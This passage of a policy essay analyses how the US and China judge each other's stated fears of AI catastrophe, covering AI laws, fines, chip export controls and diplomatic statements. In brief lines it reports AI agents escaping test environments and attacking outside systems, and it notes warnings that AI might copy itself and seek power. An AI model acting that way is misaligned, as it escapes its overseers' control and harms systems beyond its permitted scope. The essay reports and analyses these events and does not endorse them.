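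Europe does have some AI developers to protect. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI products and proposed codes of conduct instead. France wanted to help Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The three governments resisted the rules to avoid burdening these companies, even though neither was a world leader.

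The EU also takes a diplomatic risk by keeping its AI rules. Abiri describes the United States pressing its allies to loosen such rules, with Vance warning Europeans against regulation that might slow Western AI. Refusing could lead to a trade dispute with the country that supplies most of Europe's advanced AI. A government that thought the danger was imaginary might not take that risk, unless it wanted to protect privacy, help European companies or show that Washington doesn't write European law.

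In 2026 the EU delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit. They were due to start applying on 2 August, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay reveals little about fear of catastrophe, because these duties mainly concern discrimination and safety in everyday uses. It does show how durable a European statute is, since 27 countries and a parliament needed about eight months to change the deadline after the Commission proposed doing so in November 2025.

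### What the largest fines would mean to a developer

Reuters' source put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July 2026. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of that revenue. The European maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.95 billion, or about 11 days.

To see whether either fine would change a company's behaviour, suppose that a new model would add 20% to this revenue, or $13 billion a year, and that a legally required test would delay its release. The company would earn back California's fine in 40 minutes of extra sales and Europe's in 55 days. If it thought the chance of a penalty was one in four, the European fine would be worth risking to avoid a delay of more than two weeks.

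In practice, breaking the rules is less attractive in some ways. One bad release might involve several violations, a company preparing to sell shares would want to avoid the publicity, and a company that delayed a release to comply would probably recover some of the sales later. But Europe bases its fines on the previous year's turnover, which is much lower for a company growing this fast.

Fines elsewhere are closer to California's. New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation would equal 24 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, and the 10 million yuan fine in China's Cybersecurity Law would equal 12 minutes. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, a single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or two days of Anthropic's revenue. Alibaba's 2021 penalty was about 15 days of its domestic sales, which suggests how large a fine Beijing considers serious.

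When a government imposes a rule on its own AI companies, it gives up the progress they would have made without it. Even a huge fine costs the government nothing, because the money goes to its treasury. A small fine that delays a leading domestic company's model can therefore be a stronger signal of fear than a European fine of $2 billion on an American company.

### Which laws are hard to undo

The table shows who could end each of the main rules, along with what it covers and whom it binds.

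| Rule | Aimed at catastrophe? | Binds leading domestic developers? | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Hardly, mostly content | Yes, for public services | The regulators that issued them |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Only in general terms | Yes | The legislature, on the Party's instructions |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | State legislators, or Congress by overriding it |
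| White House Accord | Partly | Only those that signed | Any signatory, by walking away |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Yes | Few exist | The EU's governments and parliament together |

A statute binds a democratic government more firmly than an order or an accord does, but only while a majority supports it. Congress can also override a state statute without the state's consent.

It also matters who decides whether to enforce the law. A president who wants to restart the race may find it easier to ignore a statute than to repeal it, and an independent regulator is supposed to prevent that. The FTC was designed to be independent, with members from both parties. Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025, and in July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to challenge laws like Colorado's. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, answers to the state's voters, so Trump can't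 dismiss him. In China the Party supervises the regulators and the courts.

Private lawsuits are harder still for a government to stop, because no official has to decide to bring them. A 2008 Illinois law lets people sue companies for collecting their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. SB 53 lets an employee sue over retaliation for reporting a danger, but only the attorney general can seek fines under it. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that let injured people sue the makers of defective software, including AI. The right to sue modestly restrains reckless developers, but it applies only after someone has been hurt, and a catastrophe might leave few people able to sue.

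Legislatures can also weaken the threat of lawsuits. In 2024, Illinois reduced the damages available under its biometric privacy law after a court ruling had exposed companies to enormous claims. But the legislators had to do this openly, so a foreign embassy could have followed every step.

None of these devices works well in China, where the Party can direct the legislature, regulators and courts. A Chinese statute on loss of control would show Washington what the leadership wanted when it passed, and perhaps how officials would treat DeepSeek for a while. Beijing would need something outside its own legal system, such as foreign inspectors or a dismantled computing cluster, to show that it couldn't easily reverse its policy.

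## The documentary record: how Beijing and Washington read each other's AI warnings

Chinese and American officials have often said in public what they think motivates the other side's warnings about AI. Their statements are the most direct evidence of how each government interprets its rival's stated fears, but what officials say depends partly on their audience. A foreign ministry spokesman addresses the world, while a security minister is partly telling his own colleagues what to guard against. State newspapers argue the government's case more rudely than its diplomats can. Independent scholars speak more freely, but they don't make policy.

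Many Chinese statements express the containment reading, the view that Western talk of AI safety is a way to hold back China's technology. Many Americans similarly suspect that China will keep racing whatever agreements it signs, and that it talks about safety to improve its standing.

### How the containment reading took shape

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department said it was worried about China's armed forces and human rights abuses. Washington had said very little by then about losing control of AI, and ChatGPT didn't appear until the end of November.

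The safety appeals came later, sometimes close to new restrictions. The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls on 17 October 2023, two weeks before American and Chinese officials attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On 18 October, Xi announced the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It warns of "unpredictable risks" from AI and objects to countries that use technological monopolies to obstruct others.

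A one-off round of official talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. The Americans focused on misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese focused on American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 newsletter article whose writer has joined unofficial talks between the two sides. Some Americans complained privately that Beijing had sent diplomats and general policy officials who didn't seriously discuss the most advanced systems. A few months later, the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China.

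Distillation then became a dispute between governments. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. They added that the Chinese government probably knew (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China's Commerce Ministry replied that many AI companies use distillation and that Washington wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*).

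Amodei published his essay on pacing AI four days after the accusation. He wanted Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from evading them by smuggling chips or using data centres abroad. In the Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described how this looks from Beijing. If the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

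### What Beijing said in September 2026

The first attack came on Sunday 13 September from Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's AI development and negotiate a slowdown only once the gap was wider. It cited his proposals on chips, distillation and protecting American models from theft.

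Even this editorial warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The editorial used fear of AI to argue for giving China more access to it.

When a reporter asked about the essay on Monday, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He called for open development and didn't say whether AI might escape control.

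The Commerce Ministry responded more strongly, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. Trump had rejected the slowdown the day before.

In an editorial, China Daily, the Party's English-language newspaper, described Altman and Elon Musk's support for Amodei as "a coordinated play". It argued that they wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But it also called for China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

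On 13 September China Cyberspace, the internet regulator's magazine, published the most informative Chinese document of that week, an article on AI risk by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. It doesn't mention Amodei, and according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, there is no sign that Chen timed it to coincide with the American debate. His greatest concern was that "hostile forces" would use AI for propaganda that threatened the Party's rule. He also described AI that finds software flaws and writes programs to exploit them. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

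Chen wrote partly to tell Chinese officials what to guard against, so his article is better evidence of what the security services believe than an editorial aimed at foreigners would be. Much of it describes fear of what others might do to China with AI. He also warns that countries with a lead might cite national security to restrict technology. In the translation *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), he tells officials to treat AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. On this evidence, Chen, China's security minister, resembles the speaker who mainly fears his rival's AI, as does Bessent in Washington.

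Private opinion could be harsher. On the same Sunday, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote on his blog that Anthropic's permanent control of the best AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. He also wrote that AI would probably match his own specialist skills within a year, and that he kept building it because other companies would do so anyway. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) found that Chinese engineers overwhelmingly supported him online. These engineers have closer contact with American AI researchers than anyone else in China. Liu fears that a few American companies will own the technology, not that it will escape from them.

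### Chinese officials and experts who worry about losing control

Other Chinese documents describe the danger that worries American researchers. A safety framework published in September 2024 under the internet regulator's guidance said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing so. CNA reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website also discussed threats to human survival.

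These texts guide Chinese developers, so their drafters had less reason to write for an audience in Washington, although the frameworks also appeared in English. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. OpenAI's agents had done something very similar to Hugging Face in July.

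Some Chinese experts want joint leadership with the United States. In May AI Safety in China described an article warning that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial disasters, and arguing that only the two countries together could organise an effective response. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, sees a growing consensus that includes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a founder of the AI company Z.ai. Both have talked publicly about safety testing for AGI.

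Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, thinks Western researchers overestimate this agreement. The Chinese term *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a document that uses it may be about censorship or foreign spies. In May, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the leadership hadn't made up its mind about it.

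In *China is scared of AI*, Chan offers a reason for the hesitation. American companies expect AI that improves itself to accelerate progress soon. Chinese companies are also working on such AI, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they think the acceleration is a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree and see little reason to slow down. If Chan is right, a Chinese official could believe that Washington's fear is sincere but premature.

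Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, explains September differently. She said on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. Her explanation fits the record better than the idea that Beijing considers the danger a hoax. The Commerce Ministry and the Global Times editorial objected to American dominance of the technology, and Chen objected to leading countries that restrict it, but press reports don't quote any of them as saying that AI is harmless. Her explanation also means that proof of American fear might not achieve much, because an official in Beijing could accept the proof and still reject any plan that began by keeping China behind.

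Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, made a similar point about sovereignty. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), he said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, because it sees AI as a core capability of the state.

### The American mirror image

Trump responded to Amodei on 13 September by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also wrote on social media that his leadership and regulatory authority were enough protection, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. In Schaefer's summary, the administration argued that America couldn't risk slowing down because China wasn't.

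Amodei shares some of this worry. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down with the United States.

Other Americans doubt that a Chinese signature would help. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who think Beijing has long dissembled in arms control and military communication, and will use safety talks as cover for complaints about export controls. They can cite Geneva, where the Chinese delegation did complain about the controls.

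A sceptic can also cite an agreement from September 2015, in which Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Chinese thefts fell, but the decline had begun before the agreement, and by late 2018 an official at the US National Security Agency was accusing China of violating it. This record is a reasonable basis for wanting inspections. It is much weaker evidence on whether China fears AI, because a government can break a promise about hacking and still fear its own AI systems.

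Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese analysts were wary of an exclusive deal with Washington because it could weaken China's position as a voice for developing countries. This gives some support to the claim that China's safety diplomacy serves its international standing. But that motive doesn't rule out fear, since a frightened government would still prefer the version of AI governance that gave it more influence.

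American sceptics have the same problem as Chinese ones. Even a China that feared AI would want its own companies to have the chips, so it would complain about chip controls just as an ambitious China would. The complaint in Geneva should therefore hardly have changed an American official's estimate of whether China was afraid.

Each side also gives the other new reasons for suspicion. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that talking to China about AI was a way to understand its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese experts were already worried that the US would use joint tests of AI models to gather intelligence. Chu was trying to persuade Americans to support dialogue, but her remarks give Chinese readers a strong reason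 to oppose it.

### Would a frightened America restrict chips?

The containment reading explains why the same people who ask for caution also ask for tighter export controls, and why an American safety proposal can contain so many provisions about China. It also fits what Washington did next, which was to adopt only the half of Amodei's plan that would burden China. Trump refused to slow American companies but kept the restrictions on Chinese ones, and his Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again in November.

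Geopolitechs describes a longer pattern that some Chinese observers see, in which America asks for negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large. The interest in talks in 2026 fits this pattern, since the gap was narrowing. The Geneva talks fit it less well, because American officials sought them when most of them thought China was well behind. The interest in 2026 also had a simpler reason, which is that Mythos had just shown that AI could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale.

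The order of events fits the reading less well. Washington announced that it wanted a large lead in chips, and restricted them, before it began to talk about losing control of AI. It didn't need safety as a pretext for a policy it had already defended openly on other grounds. The fear also predates Chinese competition. Chan quotes Altman calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence back in 2015, when no Chinese company was close to challenging American ones. And Trump dismissed safety talk in September, though he would have had good reason to encourage it if it were the government's device for slowing China.

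Chinese analysts may also be too quick to assume that someone who wants to contain China can't be afraid of AI. Zhang recalls telling a Chinese acquaintance at a conference in Seoul that Amodei believes in democracy, expects AI to bring enormous power and therefore wants democracies to have it first. The man was baffled that there was nothing more to it. Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing use company accounts and opinion polls to explain American behaviour, and often miss sincere convictions. Looking for interests is a sensible way to judge claims that require no sacrifice, but finding an interest doesn't show that the speaker lacks the belief.

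A sincerely fearful United States would probably restrict chips as well, because it would want fewer dangerous systems in the world, including Chinese ones, and a longer lead so that it could slow down at home. An ambitious United States would restrict them in order to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese official initially sees a 30% chance that Washington is fearful. Suppose also that a fearful government would restrict chips with probability 90% and an ambitious one with probability 95%. After seeing the restrictions, he should lower his estimate to 29%.

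So the chip controls are almost no evidence that Washington is only pretending to fear AI catastrophe, and no evidence that its fear is real. An American official who cites them as proof of how seriously his government takes the danger is therefore mistaken too.

### When the rival bears the cost

Export controls can be expensive for the country that imposes them. When Washington blocked exports of the H20 chip in April 2025, its American maker, Nvidia, expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. But observers can't tell from such a loss whether a state is fearful or ambitious.

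The worked example shows why. In it, a rival's full slowdown was worth 60 to the fearful state and 120 to the ambitious one. Suppose that chip controls achieve half of that slowdown by force and cost either state 10 in lost sales. The controls then leave the fearful state 20 better off (30 minus 10) and the ambitious state 50 better off (60 minus 10). Both would impose them even if nobody believed what they said about AI.

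To prove that it fears AI catastrophe, a government has to give up something that an ambitious government would want to keep. An ambitious government also wants its rival to suffer a setback, so it finds a measure more attractive the more the measure burdens the rival. The rival will therefore subtract its own losses when it judges how much the government has given up.

The same test applies to several American measures that might look like caution. The June order on Anthropic's new models mainly denied foreigners access to them. A campaign against distillation protects American companies' investment, whatever it does for safety. Beijing's demands fail the test too. If China offered to discuss AI safety in return for chips, Washington would learn only that China wanted chips. China's own AI export controls, which AI Safety in China analysed in October, are no better proof of fear than the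 American ones.

A government could avoid some of this confusion by separating its own sacrifices from its demands on others. Amodei proposed a slowdown for American companies and restrictions on China in the same essay, and Chinese editorial writers concentrated on the restrictions. If a law had slowed American companies without mentioning China, they would at least have had to address what America was giving up.

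### Has restraint at home changed anyone's mind?

No senior official on either side appears to have said publicly that the other country's domestic restraint made its fear more believable. Officials who were persuaded might not admit it, since that could weaken their position in negotiations. The record contains a few partial cases.

The best example of restraint making a warning more credible is Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and initially gave access only to its own researchers and carefully chosen outsiders, because the model had found software flaws that nobody had yet fixed. The writer at Geopolitechs, who knows the Chinese debate well, took the danger more seriously after seeing the company hold back a valuable product. The writer thought that Anthropic's behaviour "says a lot", and compared its handling of Mythos to that of a high-risk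 industrial system or sensitive military technology.

But he had learned about the model, and only indirectly about Washington. Chen looked at the same model in September and saw an American capability that could damage Chinese infrastructure. When a company holds back a dangerous system, one observer can see caution while another sees a weapon being guarded, particularly if the company shares the system with partners at home.

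Domestic law seems to have persuaded fewer people. In unofficial meetings, Chinese participants have argued that if the United States were truly worried, it would first strengthen its own rules instead of racing ahead. Under signalling theory, this is almost exactly what they should ask for. The Americans answered that California's SB 53 and federal consumer protection law already applied to AI. Geopolitechs doesn't report that anyone changed position. Many Chinese analysts also doubted that American commitments would survive Congress or the next election.

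Since then, Washington has set up its pre-release review of advanced models, which companies can decline. The German Marshall Fund describes the review as strident, though nominally voluntary. Press reports of the Chinese reaction in September don't mention the review. A suspicious official could also see such a review as preparation for a demand on China. Geopolitechs predicted in May that if Washington slowed its own companies this way, it would press China to do the same to avoid being the only one slowing down.

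Americans outside government have been more willing than officials to revise their views of China. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Beijing's idea of AI safety has begun to include the dangers that worry foreign researchers. Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, has written that China cares about the same risks as Americans do. In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection of Chinese official statements. These readers were impressed mostly by Chinese documents, which take little effort to write. They were also already worried about AI, so they needed less persuading than a sceptic in the Treasury would.

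Chinese companies have also taken small steps. AI Safety in China reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model in September and curbs on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks in October. On 20 November Bessent was still calling Chinese models "dangerous". He may not have known about these steps, or may have thought them too small to matter.

Accidents and new capabilities have influenced Beijing more visibly than restraint has. The speaker on ChinaTalk attributed Beijing's growing attention to AI safety largely to the technology itself, and partly to Chinese groups that raised the subject with the leadership. Wang's warning in September described the kind of escape that had just happened in America. Schaefer thinks a major security incident is the one thing that could change Beijing's policy of releasing powerful models openly. She also expects that Beijing would share little about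 what had happened after such an incident, as it did with COVID-19.

### What relaxing the chip controls would tell Beijing

Relaxing the controls would reduce America's lead, so it might seem a natural way for Washington to prove its sincerity. It would certainly weaken the containment reading. Many Chinese analysts told Geopolitechs' writer that tightening the restrictions made American safety proposals hard to trust, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly warns that competition over chips exposes the talks to doubts about each side's intentions.

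Relaxing chip controls would be poor evidence of fear, though. A state that relaxes them lets its rival speed up somewhat in the hope that the rival will agree to a larger slowdown. If an ambitious state values slowing its rival twice as much as a fearful state does, it loses twice as much by relaxing the controls, but it also gains twice as much if the rival responds. Both would relax the controls if they expected a response. If they didn't, the state that cared more about slowing its rival would be more reluctant. That could easily be the fearful state, since it would be selling powerful chips to a rival whose AI might cause a catastrophe.

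Washington has already tried relaxing the controls, although not as a gesture about safety. In July 2025 it decided to allow Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that America was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Two weeks later, Beijing's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials later discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door. In December Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, if the American government received 25% of the revenue.

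This shows that China may treat even a relaxation as a trap, but it isn't a fair test of whether a concession could build trust, because Lutnick had announced a selfish motive for it. If Washington wanted Beijing to see a relaxation as a gesture about safety, it would need to say so at the time and probably attach conditions that an ambitious government would dislike, such as limiting its own use of the same chips.

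Relaxing the chip controls could still make a later American pause more convincing. In the worked example, a full pause proves nothing if the exploitation loss is below 30, because an ambitious state would pause too. If tight controls held that loss to 20, an ambitious state would lose 110 by pausing and gain 120 from being believed. If looser controls raised it to 120, the ambitious state would lose 210 and refuse to pause, while the fearful state would lose only 20 and still go ahead. The pause would be better evidence because China could more easily take advantage of it, and Congress would strongly oppose looser controls for the same reason.

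Chan's account is further complicated if Chinese developers think self-improving AI is far away partly because they lack computing power. In that case, the chip controls may be delaying the point at which Beijing comes to fear its own AI programme. With more chips, Beijing might become afraid sooner, but the systems that would justify its fear might also arrive sooner.

Beijing and Washington can cooperate on some things without settling which of them fears AI catastrophe. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system for AI incidents can work without strategic trust as long as both countries acknowledge they are vulnerable. But a hotline is useful only if someone answers it, and in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.
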